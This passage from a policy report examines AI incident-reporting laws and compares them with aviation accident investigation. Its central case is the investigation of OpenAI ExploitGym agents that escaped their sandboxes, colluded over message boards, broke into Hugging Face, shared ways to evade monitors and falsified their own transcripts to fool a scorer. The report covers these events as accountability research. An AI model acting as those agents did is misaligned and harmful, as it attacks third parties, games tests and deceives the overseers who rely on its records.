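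The rule against altering the system is useful because a company's first instinct may be to repair the model, which would destroy the evidence. But Article 73 may have little effect for some time. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) write in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU has delayed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. They also point out that an AI agent is not necessarily high-risk under the Act. The agent in the earlier example that canceled urgent hospital scans might therefore fall outside Article 73.

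Article 55 has applied since August 2025. It requires developers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice, published in final form in July 2025, sets the deadlines. Signatories must send a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. They must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

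The report must describe the chain of events and include a root cause analysis. Ezell and colleagues, reviewing the third draft of the code, noted that the EU had not explained how to do this analysis or what information to base it on. Without a common method, one developer might write a paragraph about a faulty filter while another examined its training data and management decisions. The code also requires signatories to keep the information they gather about an incident for five years.

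The AI Office can demand documents from a developer and, in some circumstances, evaluate the model itself. From August 2026 the Commission can also impose fines. As a regulator, the office uses its powers mainly to check compliance and assess wider risks, and the Act does not require it to establish the cause of each serious incident or publish its findings. Gardhouse and colleagues add that dividing responsibility between the AI Office and national authorities could slow a response to an agent's failure, and that governments struggle to pay for the expertise they need.

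Chatzipanagiotis's proposal to separate reporting from liability and create independent investigators would bring the EU closer to aviation's approach. *Beyond Training* supports this approach, arguing that unless operators, regulators and investigators are separate, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicize them. Winfield and colleagues explain that European aviation law already has a safe harbor, under which authorities may use information from major accident investigations only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or pursue legal claims.

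The AI Act gives companies much weaker protection. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a company does not admit wrongdoing by filing a report about a general-purpose model, but a regulator could still use the report to start a case. However, a broad safe harbor might hurt victims, because the only useful record of an AI agent's actions may be on the developer's servers, whereas lawyers can look for evidence in many places after an air crash. The limited safe harbor for NTSB reports is a possible compromise, but an AI version would have to let courts obtain transcripts.

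### California's law and a plan for Utah

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

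The law recognizes four types of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

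A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event. If an agent escaped its developer's control and damaged another company's computers, causing $10 million in losses but no injuries, the developer might therefore have nothing to report unless the agent had also deceived it. The fourth category is the most interesting for an investigator because it can cover a near miss.

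California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, and from 2027 it must publish an annual summary without naming the companies. SB 53 gives it no power to demand transcripts, test a model or interview employees. The law protects some employees who report serious dangers, so officials may hear about evidence that a company left out of its report, but they would have no clear way to obtain it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from the largest developers, including for failing to report.

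| Law | Who reports, and to whom | How fast | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Suppliers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | 15 days, with shorter limits of 10 and two days | The supplier, in cooperation with the authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk, to the AI Office | Without undue delay; two to 15 days under the voluntary code | The developer, though the AI Office has powers to obtain documents and evaluate the model |
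| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent danger to people | The law assigns nobody, so in practice the developer |

Companies normally investigate some of their own failures. Winfield and colleagues note that airlines and hospitals carry out hundreds or thousands of inquiries a year into minor incidents and near misses, often through safety departments separate from daily operations. But in aviation, an outside body takes over when an accident is serious. Under the European and Californian laws, the developer normally remains in charge of finding the cause even when people have died.

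StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a 2026 guide by Michelle Sipics, a fellow at the Aspen Policy Academy, a nonpartisan training program. She wrote it for Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office exempts some companies from certain rules so that they can try out AI products under its supervision. Under her proposal, if one of these products caused direct harm, state officials, the developer and industry experts would look for the root cause together. Participating companies would pledge in advance to publish the findings.

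This resembles the NTSB's party system. It may be easier to start than a national agency because the companies want the exemptions, and Utah could make the pledge a condition of receiving one. But if a product hurt someone while exempt from a rule that might have prevented the harm, the office would have to examine its own decision to grant the exemption. The plan would also not cover companies outside the program, which include most of those whose failures could matter nationally. Sipics told StateScoop that wider adoption was still "a ways off".

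### The industry's position

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published on May 12, 2026, supports narrow incident reporting. The forum wants governments to write definitions that specify concrete thresholds or types of harm, with input from the companies that must report. It thinks near misses should generally go through voluntary channels. It fears that broad requirements would overwhelm officials with trivial reports and discourage companies from sharing early warnings with one another.

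Experience with car safety also supports the call for precise definitions, because vague requirements there left the regulator with too little information rather than too much. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* says that when NHTSA's requirements for documents about car defects were unclear, manufacturers took advantage by denying that problems were defects or were related to safety.

The Frontier Model Forum also objects to deadlines that assume a company has completed its root cause analysis. The objection is reasonable, but reporting in two stages largely solves the problem. The EU accepts an incomplete first report, and even Ortega's 24-hour notice would need only a brief account of the events, their effects and the company's response.

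For near misses, the forum offers its own information-sharing system as a model. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and dangerous new capabilities. The brief credits this exchange with concrete improvements in safety and security but gives no examples. Only member companies had taken part so far, though the forum was exploring how to include governments and other developers.

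In the brief, the affected developer's technical, legal and security teams lead the response to an incident. They might bring in outside lawyers or forensic consultants to help find the root cause, and in serious cases they would coordinate with government agencies. The brief does not propose an independent investigator, so a developer could choose its own consultants, limit what they examined and keep their conclusions private.

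## The outside investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, July and August 2026

Two months after the Frontier Model Forum published its brief, OpenAI, a Forum member, had to decide how much of a serious failure to show outsiders. In July 2026 it was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents that were supposed to work separately in sealed environments reached the internet, exchanged messages and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13 and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that the agents were probably its own and said so publicly the next day.

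OpenAI promised to publish a technical report after a review with outside advisers, overseen by its own Safety and Security Committee, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). It also agreed to let a few outside researchers examine how the agents had behaved. Their inquiry is the closest thing so far to an independent investigation of an incident at a frontier developer.

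### The investigation METR asked for

METR is a nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI models could cause catastrophes. A week after OpenAI's disclosure, it urged AI companies to track incidents in which agents acted against the intentions of their developers or users, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. METR said independent researchers should lead these investigations or at least review them closely, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In May, METR had documented 44 such incidents in a report on models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

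An investigation of the kind METR wanted would begin with what the agents did, including whether they deceived anyone, whether they worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. It would then look for the cause in the model's training, and ask whether the developer's planned fixes would remove it. METR said investigators would need to be able to:

- run every model involved, to see whether it behaves the same way in similar situations
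- read complete transcripts, or use the original test environments to reconstruct the incident
- interview the developer's staff
- search the training data, for example to count how often similar behavior had occurred during training

Ezell and colleagues had drawn up a similar list in 2025, but they asked for documentation of the training data, whereas METR wanted to search the data itself. METR also suggested removing parts of the training data in the most thorough investigations to see how the model's behavior changed. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, but thought a narrower one could give the public some basic facts sooner.

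### The terms it got

OpenAI and METR reached an agreement on July 29, and the work began that evening. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. The only investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. OpenAI first offered them two days at its offices, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave the investigators about $400,000 worth of free use of its models to analyze the evidence.

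The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any attempts at concealment, and collaboration between agents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehavior. The question was fair and its answer was informative, though it also drew attention to a test that people outside OpenAI had designed.

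Under the agreement, the investigators could not examine how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs. These limits ruled out a root cause analysis, the main thing METR had called for the day before.

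The investigators also could not run the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI called it a "highly-persistent internal model" and had not intended to release it. It powered about 95 percent of the agents involved, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the internal model after the incident and that even its own researchers could not use it. OpenAI supplied more than 1,000 of the model's transcripts, so the investigators could read what the model had done. But they could not change its instructions and see whether it would do the same thing again, as the investigators do in Ortega's hypothetical case.

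Restricting access to a model that has just broken into another company's systems is a sensible precaution. That precaution still allows a supervised experiment in a better-sealed environment, but OpenAI gave no sign that it had offered one.

### Which dates the inquiry covered

OpenAI set the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13, but almost all the transcripts the investigators read date from July 7 or later, and they saw only one from before July 6. This is probably why *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) and the summary on Redwood's website, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), give the period as July 7 to July 13.

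OpenAI said it chose June 26 because an agent first gained administrator access that day to the internal server that supplied the agents with software, and July 13 because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. These dates make sense for an inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face alone, but they leave out the message boards that agents had been using in training since May and the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after July 13. By July 19, agents had gained administrator permissions on a group of OpenAI's computers.

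### Three visits and a growing pile of evidence

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts that it had selected and about 150,000 entries from the agents' message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI gave them about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, the full set of 1.2 million entries. In their first draft, the investigators told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions.

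Before the second draft, the investigators tested how complete their evidence was. They took 100 random messages from the board and found 15 that concerned the attack on Hugging Face. Their transcripts included only three of the agents that had written those 15. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the agents' activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators repeated their test and traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had produced them, and six more to a likely author.

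If the inquiry had ended after two days, as planned, the investigators would have based their findings on less than a third of the relevant activity. They would also not have known that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, which they learned only on the third visit. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the extra evidence, but no law or agreement required it to, and another company might have stopped providing evidence after the first draft.

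The investigators could measure how much was missing from the transcripts by comparing them with the message board. This test could be useful to future investigators. The NTSB had no such check on Boeing in the TWA 800 inquiry. The comparison has limits because OpenAI supplied both records. For some events, the investigators could also check Hugging Face's published timeline, which agreed with the transcripts about when the agents lost access to its systems.

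### What the investigators established

About 1,200 agents used the message board and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it.

Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the test was scored, according to the agents' written reasoning. Early accounts, including The Decoder's, had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, but the agents had worked out how to produce those within hours of finding one another. They wrote that they expected a scoring program to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated, an idea they got from the published paper about ExploitGym. OpenAI's version of the test did not include such a check,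 so the agents could simply have submitted the answers. A developer that responded only by hiding the answers better would have left the main motive in place.

On the seventh question, the investigators concluded that the test had contributed to the incident. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be exploited in the way the task requires. Agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat, and some had large enough budgets to keep searching for days.

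Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none did.

The investigators could not determine why a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on July 12. These included all 11 agents that had done most to coordinate the attack, which slowed sharply at that point, a day before Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out. The investigators suspected that some outside process had ended the runs, but their report does not settle whether a safeguard worked, something broke, or OpenAI was lucky.

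The investigators also found a possible cause that they were not allowed to pursue. A researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed instructions from strangers on the message board. According to OpenAI's report, the internal model had been trained during the period when agents had an unintended message board and internet access, and unintended communication, in a passage Forlini quotes, "rose sharply over the course of training." Training may therefore have rewarded the model for using message boards long before July. A search of the training data, the last item on METR's list, might have shown whether it did.

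### Most of the reading was done by AI

There was far too much evidence for three people to read. Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long (tokens are the fragments of words that models process). Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain about a billion words, and a person reading eight hours a day would need more than 20 years to read them. The investigators therefore gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched the transcripts, classified behavior and picked out passages for people to check. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

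The AI agents that the investigators used as analysts were unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the episode, it suggested that the first may have been too harsh, since other agents on the message board had approved the plan.

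GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying to them, but they were not confident they would have caught it if it had. They were less sure of their conclusions than they would have been for an incident small enough to investigate by hand.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, treated the inquiry as a real-world test of whether people can use AI to protect themselves from AI, and concluded that it had failed. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion. The investigators used a model closely connected with the agents under investigation, had six days on site to work with it, and still learned much more than they could have without it. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, does not say whether they could have used another company's model, a question raised by a commenter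 on the version posted to LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. A developer would probably object to sending its secrets to a competitor's servers, but a public investigator could run an openly available model on its own computers and compare the results.

The investigators also depended on OpenAI for access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which they used to read the evidence. The model's safety filters initially interfered with the analysis of hacking, so OpenAI provided a version without them. Between the first and third visits, OpenAI also increased tenfold the speed at which they could use the model. A legal right to transcripts would be of little use to an investigator without the computing power to read them.

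### Some of the transcripts were false

The agents had tried to deceive the scorer they expected by altering the record of their actions. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7 percent, contain commands or results that differ from what really happened. In one, an agent appears to tell the computer to print "REAL" and then pause. The recorded output is "SPOOFTEST," with no pause, because a hidden process had replaced the command.

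All the falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious tests. The agents had to prepare each one through actions that stayed visible in the transcript, and they did not seem to be trying to disguise their written reasoning. These facts limit the damage to the evidence. But the figure of 96 is a minimum, because the automated search missed some known cases. A skillful falsification would also be hard to detect.

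The transcripts had other gaps, because agents' environments sometimes reset, wiping part of the record, and some transcripts appear to end early. The investigators estimated that they had a little over 90 percent of the message board's activity from July 7 to July 13. OpenAI copied the board on July 20, a day after agents had gained enough access to OpenAI's systems to change it relatively easily. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed the board much, but could not rule that out.

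The earlier proposals for flight recorders for robots and AI systems did not deal with the possibility that agents would try to edit their own records, a problem aviation does not have. A recorder for AI agents would have to be out of their reach, ideally with a second copy that nothing in the agents' environment could change. The investigator would also need to check the transcript against records held elsewhere, such as those of the company the agents attacked.

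### What OpenAI investigated itself

OpenAI published its own 37-page report on August 26, the same day as the outside report. CrowdStrike, a security company hired by OpenAI, helped check the key findings in OpenAI's report. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it was published, and their agreement did not allow them to confirm its contents.

OpenAI's report reveals the most about the company's own conduct. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have. On June 27, a security tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using a server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents overloaded the server on July 4, and the next day staff discovered that agents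 had taken it over. OpenAI disconnected the server, made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. The agents that attacked Hugging Face started a new message board on July 8.

OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the message board at the time, and that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." It said it was still reviewing how it responds to such events. The report deserves credit for including the decision of June 27, which a company that only wanted to protect itself might have left out.

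An investigator like the NTSB would have started from that decision. It would have asked what the staff on call knew, whether they had the authority to stop an expensive test, why the observation in May had not reached their managers, and who approved the restart on July 7. In the Tempe case, similar questions led investigators from a software fault to the finding that the company had no safety department. Nobody independent of OpenAI has published answers in this case. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) asked why OpenAI had not stopped the tests and paused training once it knew about the message board.

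Other critics complained that OpenAI's report left out evidence. Forlini pointed out that it omitted OpenAI's instructions to the agents and any real examples of their messages. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, another commentary on LessWrong, objected that the report quoted almost none of the models' reasoning and did not explain the thinking of OpenAI's employees. The outside report supplied some of the missing evidence about the models but could not explain the employees' thinking.

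The limits on the outside inquiry soon looked more serious. Less than two weeks after the reports appeared, OpenAI confirmed a Reuters report that its agents had also taken over a little-used German wiki. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, cites a group of independent researchers who found that agents had made more than 15,000 edits over about two months, many of them sharing ways to cheat on tests and avoid human monitors. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the takeover for weeks. OpenAI said it considered the case similar to others it had disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such behavior. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when.

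The investigators had agreed not to pursue some questions, including whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a wider pattern. They did note in a footnote that several researchers had told them the models had tended to set up unauthorized message boards since at least May. With a broader mandate, they could have asked for a list of every known case.

### The same inquiry under NTSB rules

| | METR and Redwood's inquiry | NTSB inquiry into a major air accident |
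|---|---|---|
| Decision to investigate | OpenAI invited the investigators | The law requires the board to investigate |
| Scope | Dates set by OpenAI and seven agreed questions | Whatever bears on the cause, including management and the regulator |
| Records | OpenAI supplied them and added more on request | The board may inspect any related record and can issue subpoenas |
| Testing | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model | The board decides how to test the wreckage and can demand design data |
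| Witnesses | Nine researchers, who spoke voluntarily | The board can compel testimony |
| People and time | Three investigators, six days on site, four weeks in total | Sometimes more than 100 specialists, usually 12 to 24 months |
| The company's influence on the report | It could redact non-public information and comment on drafts | It may propose findings but takes no part in the analysis |

Comparing the times is slightly unfair to METR. The outside investigators published their report 28 days after reaching an agreement with OpenAI, within the 30 days that Annex 13 sets for a preliminary report. Its content is also like that of a preliminary report, since it mostly establishes the facts and leaves the causes for later. In aviation, however, the same investigators would then have continued the investigation, while OpenAI and METR announced no second stage.

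OpenAI's power to redact had a visible but modest effect. The investigators quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning in a private version for the company. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also withheld some details about how the internal model was trained and used. The investigators could warn readers if OpenAI removed anything important that they could not describe, and they stated that it had not, except where noted in the report. They also made some changes in response to OpenAI's comments on structure, emphasis and tone, but readers cannot tell which ones.

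### A precedent, and for what

METR and Redwood had good reasons to say the inquiry set "an excellent precedent." OpenAI brought in outsiders during its own investigation, showed them over a thousand unredacted transcripts, let them question its researchers, and agreed to let them publish conclusions that embarrassed it. The Cyber Safety Review Board had government backing and seven months to review Microsoft, but it saw no comparable raw records. One LessWrong commenter wrote that the report was much better than having only the company's account.

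Critics focused on who had controlled the investigation. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Fortune that OpenAI's terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. Nolan reports that Wildeford compared it to a plane crash inquiry in which the wreckage is already gone and the investigators have a few days to read thousands of pages of logs. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, wrote to OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope."

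Wildeford's comparison is right about the time but probably overstates how much evidence was lost. OpenAI described the internal model as encrypted, which suggests that it could still be restored. It is less certain whether the messages that agents left before July 6 survive. According to the outside report, OpenAI attested that it had erased them when it switched to a new server, but OpenAI wrote in its own report that it preserved the old server's storage. If that storage includes the messages, a later investigator with legal powers might still be able to read them.

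David Krueger, who studies AI at the University of Montreal, said that even with more time, groups like METR would need the companies' permission to do their work, so they would have to consider how much criticism they could publish without losing that permission. He wanted dozens of investigators, from organizations that were not trying to maintain a relationship with the company, to have as much time and access as they needed.

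The investigators conceded part of this point in a footnote. Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR's work relies on good relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said these concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. Independent funding would not remove this pressure, since METR already refuses funding from AI companies, although it uses a significant amount of free model access.

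This concern was only partly selfish. As long as cooperation is voluntary, a harsh report could lead the next company to hide its incident from the public. The NTSB does not face this risk, because an airline cannot refuse to have its crash investigated. However, the nine OpenAI researchers, whom the investigators described as forthcoming, might have said less under subpoena with a lawyer beside them. A limited safe harbor like the NTSB's would reduce this problem.

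METR's next published reviews show how much the terms depend on each company. Both examined Anthropic, and neither concerned a particular incident. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of their review. It did neither, and they expected different terms in future. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. If a company applied the same terms to an incident investigation, the public would learn the investigators' conclusions but would have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

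## Bills, rules and inquiries in the United States after the incident

OpenAI could set the terms of METR's inquiry because no American agency had the job of running one. In the following months members of Congress introduced several bills on advanced AI, the White House told developers to disclose incidents, and prosecutors began asking OpenAI for records. An investigator like the NTSB would need the power to compel evidence and to publish an independent finding of cause, but most of these measures would provide only one of those powers or neither.

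### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, six House members from both parties proposed the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Any developer that had trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations would have to report critical safety incidents to this official.

The bill uses nearly the same four types of incident as California's SB 53, but for two of them, loss of control of a model and unauthorized access to its weights, it drops the requirement that someone die or be injured. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. If lives were at imminent risk, the developer would have to alert the police within 24 hours.

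The bill does not define loss of control, so the due date for a report on the July incident would have depended on which event started the reporting period. OpenAI's staff discovered on July 5 that agents had taken over an internal server. If that counted, the report would have been due on July 8, three days before the agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems. If the period started only on July 20, when OpenAI concluded that the attackers were probably its own agents, the report would have been due two days after the company told the public.

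An early report would have helped only if someone had followed it up. Under the bill, unless the Commerce Department requires more by regulation, the developer need only give the date, explain why the event qualifies, and state whether it involved internal use of the model. The Under Secretary must review the report, but the bill includes no power to subpoena the developer's records or staff.

Commerce would have an indirect way to get evidence from the largest developers. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private assessor licensed by Commerce. OpenAI would almost certainly qualify. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after a critical safety incident. The developer would have to give the verifier access to staff, systems and unredacted records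 or risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Commerce could then ask for the verifier's report and supporting material. METR could not run the model behind most of the attack, but a verifier with a legal right of access to the developer's systems would have a good argument for being allowed to run it.

Even so, a verifier would not be well suited to investigating incidents. It would judge whether a company's safety plan, management and monitoring are adequate. That could easily include OpenAI's decision on June 27 to let the test continue, but the bill does not require the verifier to establish what caused an incident. It would also have been assessing the same company at least every six months, so it might have to admit that it had missed the problem.

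Under the bill, Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophic risk, unless the verifier had identified the weakness and recommended adequate repairs that the developer failed to make. A verifier could therefore put itself out of business by reporting a cause it had missed. The wording may let Commerce order the assessment from a different verifier, which would avoid much of this problem.

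The public might not learn the result. Developers would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each regular assessment within 30 days, but it is unclear whether this duty extends to an assessment ordered after an incident. Commerce could review redactions that other officials thought excessive. Its yearly report to Congress, due from 2028, would contain only anonymous, aggregated information about incidents. Verifiers would also not be available immediately. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers could then wait until a year after Commerce licensed the first available verifier.

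The bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for incident reporting or for outside assessments of catastrophic risk, including requirements to hand over models, training data or test results for such an assessment. It would probably prevent a state from setting up its own AI investigator with the power to demand a developer's records. State officials could still enforce laws that apply to businesses in general.

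### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) the same day. The bill would let federal officials order companies to shut down models that put human life or the economy at risk, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Its text is dated July 13, a week before OpenAI realized that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the sponsors drafted it before they could have known about the incident.

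Unlike the FRONTIER Act, this bill includes subpoena power. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, could compel testimony and documents and conduct investigations in the United States and, where the law allows, abroad. It could fine a company up to $2 million a day for a violation, or $20 million a day for violating the bill's emergency provisions. By comparison, the NTSB's civil fines are capped at $1,000 a day.

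A company that received an emergency order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (data recorded automatically while a system runs). But the department could issue an order only after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that an incident had occurred. By then some evidence might be gone. OpenAI replaced the server that held its agents' earliest messages before anyone outside the company knew there was a problem, and it is still uncertain whether those messages survive.

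The bill also may not have applied to the July incident. It covers incidents in which an AI system sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides its actions from a monitor, causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct, or pursues a goal nobody intended, but only if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing." OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test of their hacking skills when they attacked Hugging Face, so the company could argue that the exclusion applied. The department could reply that the test was no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet, and that Hugging Face had never agreed to take part. The department's argument seems stronger, but a company could spend months in court defending the exclusion while investigators waited for its records.

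The bill would give the department strong powers over the company but would not require it to publish a finding of cause. Its reports to Congress would cover the orders it issued, the reasons for them and the companies involved. Nonpublic information submitted by the company would be exempt from public records laws. The department would also not be independent, because it would write and enforce the rules on shutdowns as well as investigate.

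### The Senate's proposals

Just before OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, announced a bill that would require companies with the most powerful models to submit them to the National Security Agency for testing before release. After the disclosure, he told Reuters that the incident was "precisely why we need secure testing" with government agencies involved.

Warner's bill also included an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, which appears in a section on testing models "prior to public release" (U.S. Senate, 2026). The board would develop and periodically reassess the technical evaluations used to decide which models the law covers, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. After a test, the NSA's director would share nonbinding guidance with the company.

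Testing before release would have done little to prevent the July incident, because OpenAI had not intended to release the model behind most of the attack, and the attack happened while the company was testing it. The most useful check would have been a review of the environment where OpenAI ran its own tests.

By mid-September, Senate negotiators were working on a broader draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later the bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), and it was unclear whether senators would introduce anything before the November election.

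On September 29 Warner asked the Senate to pass a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which proposed an AI Safety Board. He used unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if one senator objects, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. Warner promised to keep pushing, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. One objection is little evidence of how the whole Senate would have voted. If the board was meant to do the same work as the one in Warner's July bill, it would have set tests for models and left investigations to someone else.

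Advocacy groups did not make an investigator one of their main demands either. On September 16, groups including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding federal safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further, and called these the minimum they would expect from a federal law. They mentioned the summer's incidents repeatedly but did not ask for anyone to investigate them.

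In the letter, the groups also accepted that AI companies' voluntary agreements to give outsiders more insight into their work were progress, but objected that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to." That was METR's experience too. OpenAI's agreement provided access to transcripts, but a company can leave out of such an agreement the questions it does not want answered.

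Representatives Torres and Luttrell introduced a House bill in November, less than seven weeks before the congressional session ended. It is closer to the older proposals, because its board within CISA would investigate AI incidents as well as hacks. By then attention had moved to the next Congress, where Democrats were debating how to regulate AI quickly and one senator had proposed a select committee on the subject, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

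### Below California's threshold

California's reporting law had been in force for six months when the agents attacked Hugging Face, but state officials said the incident did not meet the law's threshold for a mandatory report. Zaheed Kara recounts this in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 18, 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI policy research organization.

The wording of the law suggests why. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and the agents hurt nobody. Deceiving the developer can count without injury, but only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of a catastrophe. Some of the agents falsified their transcripts, but a few harmless test commands in a falsified transcript would be weak evidence of such a risk. The law therefore did not require a report of one of the most serious known failures of a frontier developer's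 controls.

OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU law does not require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learn with the rest of the industry. GovAI points out that the public learned about the year's incidents from researchers, government evaluators, the companies that had been attacked, and the AI companies themselves, rather than through reporting laws.

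The brief makes seven recommendations to policymakers in the EU and US states. The two House bills would implement some of these, most of them only partly.

| GovAI's recommendation | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | No separate category, though some reportable incidents need not cause harm | No separate category, though some reportable incidents need not cause harm |
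| Cover models during training, evaluation and internal use | Covers internal use | Excludes structured testing |
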